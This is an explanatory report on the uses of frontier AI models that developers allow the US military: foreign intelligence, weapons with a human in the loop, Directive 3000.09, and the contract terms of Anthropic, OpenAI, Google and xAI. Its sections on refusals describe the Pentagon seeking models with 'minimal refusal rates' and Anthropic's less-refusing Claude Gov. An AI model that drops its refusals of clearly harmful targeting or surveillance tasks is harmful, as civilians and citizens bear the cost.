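# Which military uses of AI a frontier developer might permit: foreign intelligence and weapons with a human in the loop

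## The two uses and the terms needed to discuss them

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Its customers include armed forces and intelligence agencies. Each developer publishes a usage policy that sets rules for what customers may do with its models, and a government contract can change those rules. Developers often permit foreign intelligence work but refuse mass domestic surveillance, and permit weapons with a human in the loop but refuse fully autonomous weapons. Foreign intelligence is the collection and analysis of information about foreign states, organisations and persons for a government. Mass domestic surveillance is the collection or combination of data on a country's own population at scale, without individual suspicion. A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only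 after a person approves the attack. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

In early 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025) pressed Anthropic to accept "all lawful use" of its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company agreed to most of this but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Much of the disagreement since then has been about the line between permitted and refused uses, which is hard to discuss without fairly exact terms.

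### What a developer sells and where it can set limits

A government buys access to a model either from the developer's cloud service or through a contractor whose software includes it. The model takes in text, images and files, and returns text or code. As an agent, it can also operate other programs. The same model can draft a leave policy and summarise an intercepted phone call, so a developer that wants limits has to attach them to uses. It can do so in four places.

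The contract records what the customer has promised, but it helps the developer only if the developer finds out about a breach. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids ordinary customers from developing weapons, building targeting software or tracking people without their consent, but it lets Anthropic write different terms for "certain governmental customers" if the company judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. Some contracts go further, with an "any lawful use" clause that lets the government use the model for anything the law allows, regardless of the developer's own policy.

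A developer can limit how a model is used by training it to decline certain requests, such as help with making a nerve agent. The model keeps this behaviour wherever it is deployed. The method is imprecise, because a rescue team and a strike planner could ask the same question about how many people sleep in a building.

A filter is a program, separate from the model, that blocks particular inputs or outputs. Monitoring means that staff or software check traffic for signs of misuse. Anthropic uses both, and may slow, suspend or end a customer's access if it suspects a violation.

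Finally, where the model runs affects how much of the rest the developer can still do. A company can inspect traffic, update the model and switch it off on its own servers, but it may not be able to see any of the traffic on a classified government network. In late 2024, Anthropic made Claude available through the defence contractor Palantir, on a platform with security clearance up to "secret". According to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Claude was by public accounts the first large language model inside classified systems. The magazine also raised the possibility that nobody at Anthropic could tell where Claude's analytical work there ended and targeting began.

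US policy now restricts the technical options. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, orders agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval. Read strictly, this rules out an off-switch that the developer controls, and probably also a filter that the developer can tighten at will. It would still seem to allow refusals that the developer trained in before delivery and that the government accepted.

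### The range of national security uses

The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, as NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) noted in its coverage of a congressional audit. The main categories run roughly from the least contentious to the most:

| Use | What an AI system does |
|---|---|
| Office work and logistics | Drafts documents, writes software, plans deliveries of spare parts |
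| Modelling | Builds and runs simulations of battles, supply needs or equipment wear |
| Cyber defence | Finds flaws in the government's own networks and sorts security alerts |
| Intelligence analysis | Translates, summarises and connects reports on foreign subjects |
| Operational planning | Drafts and compares possible courses of action |
| Target proposal | Lists, ranks and describes things or people that forces might attack |
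| Weapon guidance | Steers a weapon to a target that a person has chosen |
| Fully autonomous attack | Selects a target and attacks it with no further human action |

The table's order is approximate. For example, a plan to evacuate civilians troubles fewer people than a file on a foreign journalist, even though planning is lower in the table than analysis.

Two Pentagon measures from autumn 2026 belong in the first row: guidance on AI-assisted software development, in force since September 8 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*), and a trial in which AI helps to manage the classification of documents (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). At the other end of the table, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* found no public evidence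 of Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. A frontier developer's decision therefore matters most at present in the middle rows, from intelligence analysis to target proposal. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, takes a similar view, ranking the spread of modern AI across wider military operations as a more urgent problem than autonomy itself.

### The stages of intelligence work

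Textbooks usually divide intelligence work into five stages, and a language model can take part in each:

1. Tasking. Officials decide what they want to know, for instance whether a neighbouring army is preparing to move. A model can turn the broad question into a list of specific ones and check which of them existing reports already answer.
2. Collection. Agencies intercept messages, take satellite pictures, recruit informants and gather public material. Sensors and people do most of this. A model can search public sources, suggest search terms, or write the code that pulls data from a source.
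3. Processing. Staff turn raw material into something an analyst can read. A model transcribes, translates, removes duplicates, extracts names and places, and ranks items by likely relevance.
4. Analysis. Analysts work out what the material means and how sure they are. A model can assemble a timeline, link two names that may belong to one person, or argue for a rival explanation.
5. Reporting. The agency writes up its findings for those who asked. A model drafts the report and shortens it for a busy reader, and may drop a caveat in doing so.

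Processing is where the saving in labour is easiest to see.

**Example (invented): a backlog of intercepted messages**

A listening station records 40,000 text messages from the phones of a foreign army's supply officers. If a linguist needs three minutes to read, judge and summarize each message, reading them all takes 2,000 hours, which is about a working year for one linguist or five weeks for a team of ten.

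Now suppose a model first translates and ranks all 40,000. The linguists read the top 2,000 in the original language (100 hours), plus a random 1,000 of the rest as a check (50 hours). The job takes 150 hours, or 7.5% of the original time.

Suppose also that 200 of the messages matter and that the model ranks 180 of them in the top 2,000. The other 20 are among the 38,000 low-ranked messages, nearly all of which will go unread. The random check has only about a 41% chance of finding any of them. Yet without the model, the linguists could read only 3,000 messages in the same 150 hours, and if they picked those at random, they could expect to find 15 that matter.

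Random picking understates what real linguists would find, since they would start from known names and numbers. Still, the example illustrates the general tradeoff. The agency finds far more per hour, but its mistakes end up in the material that people no longer read.

A model can rank 40,000 messages between citizens as fast as it can rank messages between foreigners. Anthropic cited this ability to automate the analysis of huge amounts of data, including data about Americans, as one reason for its surveillance restriction. Foreign collection can also capture a citizen's communications while a foreigner is the target, which is usually called incidental collection. If one of the supply officers writes to a cousin in Ohio, the station holds the cousin's replies too. Under the old method those replies might have gone unread, but once a model has translated and indexed the whole batch, anyone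 with access can search for them.

### The targeting cycle and the loop

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target to attacking it and assessing the result. For targets that appear at short notice, US forces use six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. For example, software or analysts might find a possible mobile missile launcher in satellite pictures, then fix its position and confirm what it is. Sensors track it as it drives. In the "target" step, staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and check the rules of engagement, and a commander decides whether to attack. Forces engage by releasing the weapon, and afterwards someone assesses the damage and considers whether to strike again.

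The "loop" terms describe how the cycle moves from the decision to the release. With a human in the loop, the weapon is not released until a person approves the attack. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds unless a supervising person stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. These terms don't cover the earlier steps, so a commander who approves a strike after only a brief look is still in the loop, even if software found the launcher, identified it, followed it and put it at the top of a list. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard, which requires that a person understand the attack, be able to change it and answer for it. Whether the commander's approval meets that standard is a separate moral question.

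A weapon can also be partially autonomous, automating some steps, such as navigation or final guidance, after a person has chosen the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and each drone could adjust its own path after losing the radio signal.

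The same hardware can fall into more than one category. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator *on* the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each possible target, which means the operator is *in* the loop. A buyer's operating procedure, or a later change to it, can determine the category without any change to the drone. Fully autonomous weapons also predate language models. Just Security counts Israel's Harpy, which could detect and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s, as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

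### Decision support and weapon control

A decision-support system proposes, ranks or describes targets or options but does not itself release a weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that a House of Representatives subcommittee proposed controls on such systems in June 2026. The proposal covers software for operational planning, target development, "weaponeering" (matching a weapon to a target) and recommendations to engage. Weapon control means software that steers or fires the weapon. A large language model in a data centre suits the staff work before a strike much better than the last seconds of a drone's flight, so a frontier developer is mostly selling decision support.

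Some specialists doubt that the distinction is very useful. Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that software that generates long target lists for human approval has in effect automated targeting, even though it falls outside the narrow definition of an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, goes further and proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the most consequential software under weapons rules, but officials would have to decide which of the many programs on a headquarters network count, when even an ordinary translation tool feeds the target list.

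### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's own rules on the subject are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current definitions come from the revision of January 2023, Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023):

- An autonomous weapon system can, after someone has switched it on, choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose operators can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.
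- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and prioritise targets, time the shot and guide itself in.
- A specific target group is a discrete set, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. "All tanks of this model" does not qualify.

In-the-loop weapons correspond roughly to the directive's semi-autonomous category, and on-the-loop weapons to its operator-supervised category, which it classes as autonomous. In ordinary speech, however, people often use "fully autonomous" only for weapons that nobody supervises. If a developer bans "fully autonomous weapons" without defining the term, it is unclear whether the ban covers on-the-loop weapons.

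The boundary of a target group is also uncertain. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected.

The directive requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. It does not require a human in the loop, and it leaves "appropriate" undefined. In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, the US described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment varies with the setting. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*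 pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy.

The directive requires autonomous weapons to be reviewed but does not ban them. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different three must approve it before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or any system that is not a weapon system. On a plain reading, nor does it cover a language model that drafts target lists on a server, unless the Pentagon fields the model as part of a weapon.

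NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5, 2026, or until September 3, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. No new version appears to have received press coverage by early December. The Pentagon could have issued one with little publicity, but the 2023 wording remains the safest guide. The Pentagon has meanwhile continued with a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, for which an internal memo set near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

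Congress may define the human role itself. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026, which keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A person who supervises a system and can intervene is a human on the loop, so even this draft would not require a person to approve each attack.

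## What developers' policies and contracts allow

US policy does not require a person to approve each attack, so any such rule has to come from the developer's usage policy or contract. Limits on much domestic surveillance also have to come from the developer, because US agencies can legally buy records of citizens' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Developers' agreements are only partly public. Companies have published some clauses and reporters have obtained others, but the Pentagon has redacted many.

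### From bans to exceptions, 2018 to 2025

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all once had rules against most military work, and all four loosened them between January 2024 and February 2025.

In its 2018 AI principles, Google pledged not to pursue weapons or surveillance technology. It deleted that pledge in February 2025, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. OpenAI's usage policy banned military use by name until January 2024. Kundu's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* reports that by June 2025 the company had a one-year Pentagon contract for prototypes in "both warfighting and enterprise domains".

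Meta forbade military and espionage uses in the licence for its Llama models, then in November 2024 made an exception for US defence and security agencies and their contractors. Anyone can download Llama and run it on their own computers, so Meta cannot filter, monitor or shut off a copy once it is in use. The exception therefore gave defence users legal permission for uses that were already technically possible.

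Anthropic started with intelligence, announcing contractual exceptions in June 2024 that let selected agencies use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Its examples were fighting human trafficking, exposing covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military moves early enough for diplomats to act. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons.

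The permission covers uses closer to combat than the examples suggest. Analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence includes working out where a foreign general sleeps, and a military command could later use that finding to plan a strike. But the word "analysis" covers only the later stages of intelligence work. It doesn't obviously cover collection, such as writing the code that breaks into a foreign ministry's network.

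### The 2025 awards and the "any lawful use" order

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become part of SpaceX. Each award allowed the government to spend up to $200 million, but early payments can be far smaller. OpenAI's June contract, for example, started with $2 million.

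The best source on these agreements is a set of more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept, an investigative news site, obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The fields ranged from warfighting and automated decisions to logistics and intelligence. All four agreements also set up an exchange of information between the company and the Pentagon.

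The contracts also required the developers to forecast risks from their own upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest and argued for independent assessment instead. Khlaaf has a point, although a developer knows things about its next model that no outsider can. The requirement makes the developer an adviser as well as a supplier, which gives it some influence that would not appear in a list of permitted uses.

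The Pentagon then set out to remove the developers' own limits. In the Department of War (2026) strategy memorandum, signed on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told procurement officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. The memorandum also requires models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange for new models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to find out how they behave on military tasks. The memorandum makes that speed a primary criterion for buying models.

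AI used under an "any lawful use" clause is still subject to the law of war. According to Defense One (2026), the clause holds AI to the same legal standard that the Pentagon uses for force in general, and to nothing stricter. The clause matters most where the law sets few limits, which is the case for both of the uses that Anthropic refused. Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare (Warren, 2026). Fortune (2026) quoted Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, as saying that agencies may lawfully buy personal information from brokers, and that using AI to analyse enough of it may in effect be mass surveillance.

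### OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks on February 27, 2026, and published parts of it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", so the Pentagon needs no special permission to use it in a weapon with a human in the loop.

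Under the next sentence, the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". How much the ban restricts therefore depends on when those rules require human control.

**Example (invented): applying the clause**

Suppose the Pentagon wants a model to assign targets to a drone swarm, with nobody approving the individual attacks. No statute requires human control, so whether the contract's ban applies depends on Pentagon policy. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a review by senior officials. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that this amounts to requiring human control. A lawyer for the Pentagon could answer that the directive provides for approving autonomous weapons, so policy does not require human control in an approved case. If the Pentagon's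 lawyer is right, the ban does not apply to the swarm. If the Pentagon later rewrites the directive, the ban's scope may change without any amendment to the contract.

OpenAI denied that last step. It said in published answers to questions that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, added on social media that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

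Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argued that the published words do not achieve this. When a contract refers to "lawful" purposes without giving a date, they wrote, US courts take it to mean lawful when someone performs the contract. They relied on two main cases:

- In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railway had given a couple free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress later banned free passes, and the Supreme Court held that the couple could no longer enforce the deal.
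- In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had contracts that required them to comply with "all applicable" statutes and regulations. The Court read this as a duty to obey new rules as they arose. The government could still owe damages for changing the rules, but it could not sign away its power to change them.

They also pointed out that lawyers can tie a contract to the law as it stood on the signing date by including what is usually called a freezing or stabilization clause, which investors in foreign countries sometimes obtain. The published text of OpenAI's contract has no such clause.

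OpenAI's best textual support is a third sentence, which cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, January 25, 2023, and says AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "must undergo" rigorous testing. Howard and Versweyveld read this sentence as only describing the directive, but a court might read "must" as a duty under the contract. That duty would require testing the weapon, but not keeping a person in control of it.

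The court cases also prove somewhat less than the article suggests, because they are mainly about the power of legislatures to change the law, whereas the policy at issue here is the Pentagon's own. Nothing in *Mottley* stops a department from promising one supplier that it will keep to an old internal policy, if the contract says so plainly. But the clauses OpenAI published don't say so. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out that the contract holds the Pentagon to its own policy, which it can change whenever it wants. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, also thought the clauses amounted to "all lawful use". Based on the text OpenAI chose to publish, the critics' reading is better.

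### OpenAI's technical limits

OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as contract terms. Its agreement covers only models that run in the cloud and excludes "edge devices", meaning computers on board a vehicle or weapon. OpenAI says its models therefore could not power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need a model on the device. The company also runs its own filters, over which it says it has "full discretion", and has security-cleared staff working alongside the government.

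This is an obstacle for a drone that has to keep working after it loses its radio link, but less so for a weapon that stays connected, because a model on a server could choose targets and send coordinates to a launcher. OpenAI would then depend on its filters and staff to notice such use.

OpenAI's control over the filters may also have weakened in June, when NSPM-11 required government approval for material changes to systems in use. That requirement is hard to reconcile with "full discretion" over a safety filter, and the clauses OpenAI published in February and March do not settle which one prevails.

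### The March amendment on surveillance

OpenAI's original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of existing laws. The clause apparently allowed monitoring under some constraint, and it did not make clear whether data bought from a broker counted as private. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, conceded that the wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could make surveillance legally possible.

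On March 2 OpenAI announced an amendment with two new paragraphs. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", consistent with applicable laws. By itself, that could mean only that the Pentagon will not break the law. The second prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. The law otherwise allows agencies to buy such data, so for this one practice OpenAI got a limit that goes beyond current law.

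The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave out incidental collection. Suppose the foreign supply officer from the earlier example writes to a cousin in Ohio. If an analyst asks the model for everything on the cousin, that looks like deliberate monitoring. If the model summarises all the officer's correspondence and the cousin appears in the summary, it probably isn't. Warren asked the Pentagon whether its AI contracts allow this kind of incidental surveillance.

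OpenAI also said it had been assured that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement. The NSA is the main US agency for intercepting foreign communications, so this excludes OpenAI from a large part of foreign intelligence work for now. The contract still mentions "intelligence activities" with a "defined foreign intelligence purpose", which suggests that intelligence staff elsewhere in the armed forces may use the models. OpenAI describes the assurance separately from the new contract language it quotes, so the NSA exclusion may not be in the contract.

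### Google's statement of intentions

Google's agreement for classified work dates from April 27, 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official confirmed the deal existed. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had amended its existing contract and would provide access through an API, which lets the customer's software call the model directly. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported the terms. Reuters relayed them in *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (Shah, 2026) but could not verify them.

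According to that account, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons, a term that here also covers choosing targets, without "appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement also gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

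The wording has three weaknesses. It uses "should not", which states a shared intention, rather than "shall not", which would normally create a duty. The reported text doesn't define "appropriate", and neither does Directive 3000.09. The phrase "without appropriate human oversight" might also qualify the surveillance limit, in which case the terms would allow mass surveillance with human oversight. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

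Google's clause is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, though. It mentions target selection, so it covers decision-support systems that propose targets, where frontier models are more likely to be used. If the clause were binding and defined "appropriate", it would be the most useful limit in any of these contracts. Woo reported in The Information during the talks that Google had proposed additional language to limit how the Pentagon could use its AI.

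Google has been stricter about what it builds itself. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for software to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for drone swarms. The official reason was a lack of resources, but The Next Web, citing records that Bloomberg had seen, reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google has therefore declined to make a weapon-specific product while selling a general model that a customer could adapt for much the same use. The Next Web also argued that Google cannot see how the model is used on networks cut off from the internet. If so, the company would probably learn of such an adaptation only if somebody told it.

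### xAI and the other suppliers

xAI agreed to "all lawful use" of its Grok models on classified systems in February 2026, a few days before OpenAI signed. A defence official confirmed the agreement to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), and xAI did not respond to the outlet's questions. Those reports mention no limits beyond the law.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Fortune (2026) that month described the terms Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted as similar to Google's. According to Warren, Reflection had not publicly released a model when it received its agreement.

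A government customer can also use one company's model through another company's service. *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* (Urwin, 2026) noted that OpenAI signed a further contract to supply US defence agencies through Amazon's cloud. If the limits of February and March don't apply to that contract, an agency could avoid them by buying the same model through Amazon.

### Anthropic's page, statement and court papers

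Anthropic's documents seem to contradict each other. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a public help page whose wording predates February 2026, lets selected government bodies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. All other restrictions remain, including those on domestic surveillance and on "the design or use of weapons". Read literally, the page forbids using Claude in any weapon, including one that fires only after a person approves.

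Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a much more permissive position on February 26, the day before the Pentagon's deadline for accepting its terms. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy". He supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and listed operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's existing uses of Claude. He refused only mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which he said had never been part of Anthropic's Pentagon contracts.

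Amodei gave different reasons for the two refusals. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that better technology would not remove. He said fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current models are too unreliable to power them and proper oversight does not yet exist. He offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, so this refusal could end if the models improve enough.

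The court papers help explain why the public page and the statement differ. In its March 2026 complaint, Anthropic said it does not hold the military to the same restrictions as civilian customers. A government addendum to the Usage Policy permits analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence. Anthropic also trains separate models, called Claude Gov, which are less likely to refuse requests about classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. The complaint lists software engineering for offensive cyber operations among Claude's defence applications. The public page evidently gave one example of an exception, and some contracts allowed considerably more.

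The complaint was written to win a case, and it paraphrases the contracts more than it quotes them. It doesn't show whether any contract mentions partially autonomous weapons by name. It does include an admission that Anthropic has never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. The company therefore has no measured failure rate for that task, and its doubts about reliability come from what it knows about language models in general, such as their tendency to state falsehoods confidently and to give different answers to the same prompt.

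Under the definitions in both documents, Anthropic would allow weapons with a human on the loop, which the Pentagon classes as autonomous. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people "out of the loop entirely", and the complaint refers to lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight". Someone who watches a weapon and can stop it is providing oversight. The complaint also cites an NBC News report that Anthropic had accepted the use of its systems for missile defence, where supervised automatic fire is common because nobody has time to approve each shot. Anthropic's position may therefore be less strict than the popular summary of it, which is that a person must approve every attack.

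### Refusals and "minimal refusal rates"

A model may refuse a task even when the contract permits it. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for instance, refuses to rank people as targets for drone strikes. A developer that sells to an army therefore has to decide how far to reduce such refusals, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

What OpenAI agreed to do about refusals is disputed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of the contract, labelled P00003, that required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security use that "have minimal refusal rates". On February 6, both sides signed a separate document that records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003.

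OpenAI says the released text was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon took it out. The government's account has been less steady. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and some days afterwards said it was not the final one. The Pentagon maintains that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received bore a draft mark. (The outlet is also suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case.)

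The Pentagon clearly wanted such a model, since even OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the language. It is still unclear whether OpenAI agreed to build one under another description. Its February 27 contract has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government has redacted all the text under it. The denials also concern only a phrase, and a developer could greatly reduce refusals without using it. Doing so would be consistent with OpenAI's public assurance that it does not supply "guardrails off" models.

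Google's reported terms address the same matter more explicitly, requiring the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

### The terms side by side

The entries for OpenAI come from extracts it published, those for Anthropic from its statement and complaint, and those for Google and xAI from press reports.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
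| Foreign intelligence | Permits lawful analysis | Permits it, but reports that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement | Permits any lawful use | Permits any lawful use |
| Weapons with human approval | Supports partially autonomous weapons; exact contract wording unknown | Permits any lawful use | Permits any lawful use, with "appropriate" oversight of target selection | Permits any lawful use |
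| Autonomous weapons | Refuses those without human oversight | Bans directing them only where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" without appropriate oversight | No known limit beyond the law |
| Domestic surveillance | Refuses mass surveillance | Bans deliberate surveillance, including with bought data | "Should not" on a mass scale | No known limit beyond the law |
| Who may change safety settings | Anthropic trains the models; contract terms unknown | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, at the government's request | Unknown |
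| Where the model runs | Classified networks, partly through contractors such as Palantir | Cloud only, on classified networks | Classified networks, through an API | Classified systems |
| Veto over operations | None, by its own account | None published; may end the contract after a breach | None, expressly | None known |

The bottom row varies least. Anthropic says in its complaint that its Usage Policy gives it no special ability to oversee or second-guess military decisions, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation. The companies differ over which categories of use they exclude in advance.

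### Developers outside the United States

Much less is public about terms elsewhere. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, the leading French developer of general-purpose models. The Next Web contrasts the American contracts with the approach of Helsing, a European defence company whose products, such as an AI-equipped submarine, have a defined military purpose from the start. A system with one purpose is harder to turn to domestic surveillance than a general model, but a narrow design doesn't guarantee that a person approves each attack. Helsing is also not a frontier developer in the sense used here. In China, DeepSeek's early model licence forbade military use, but the company released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that imposes no limits on use. Any army can run that model without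 DeepSeek's permission, so a refusal by an American company has less practical effect, at least for tasks that an older open model can handle.

### What secrecy hides

Part of the secrecy comes from the type of contract. The 2025 awards are "other transaction agreements", which fall outside ordinary federal purchasing rules. Poulson, writing about an OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command, explained that these agreements are exempt from disclosure on the government's public spending website. A reader of that site could miss the most important military AI contracts.

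By September 2026, The Intercept's lawsuit had produced a heavily redacted contract for OpenAI's classified deployment, but no equivalent for the other companies. The redactions make it unclear what the "national security problem sets" on which OpenAI was to refine its models contain. They could be translation exercises or target lists. Hegseth's January memorandum also has a classified annex, with further AI initiatives that the public version does not describe.

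Members of Congress have also had trouble getting answers. In July, Senator Warren wrote that the Pentagon had given no details of the May agreements except that they cover lawful use on classified systems. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements and whether they were identical. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February, and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower language that it denied to Anthropic. OpenAI says it asked the government to offer its own terms to every developer, so an answer to Warren's last question would show whether Anthropic turned down the same deal or a different one.

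Even complete contracts would not reveal how the Pentagon uses the models. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that developers have to find a way to ensure that the Pentagon keeps to the terms it accepts, and one person called technical infrastructure and later oversight "the whole game". OpenAI claims to have both, with its own filters and cleared staff. If The Next Web is right about the isolated networks, Google has neither and would have to trust the Pentagon to comply.

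## Moral and legal arguments on spying on foreign states

No treaty bans espionage in peacetime, so a contract that allows "any lawful use" of a model allows nearly all spying abroad. A developer that wants a stricter standard has to base it on moral arguments, but philosophers have written far less about spying than about war.

### When spying is justified

The fullest philosophical defence of espionage is *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* (2022) by Cécile Fabre, a philosopher at Oxford. She holds that spying always needs a justification, because political communities have a right to keep secrets that rests on their members' interests in security and self-government. In her view, spying can be justified if the people spied on have lost their claim to secrecy, for instance by helping to prepare an unjust attack, or if a much greater good outweighs that claim.

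In *Espionage, Ethics, and Law*, a later reply to three critics, Fabre (2024) restates the thesis that spying is justified only as a means to thwart violations of fundamental moral rights, and only if it is necessary, proportionate and likely to work. When those conditions hold, spying can become a duty. Suppose a government declines to gather intelligence on a region, knowing that its drone crews will kill civilians there as a result. In Fabre's view, the government wrongs both the civilians and the crews, whom it has led into killing people they believe they must not target. The duty extends to building an intelligence agency in advance, since a government cannot improvise one when the need arises.

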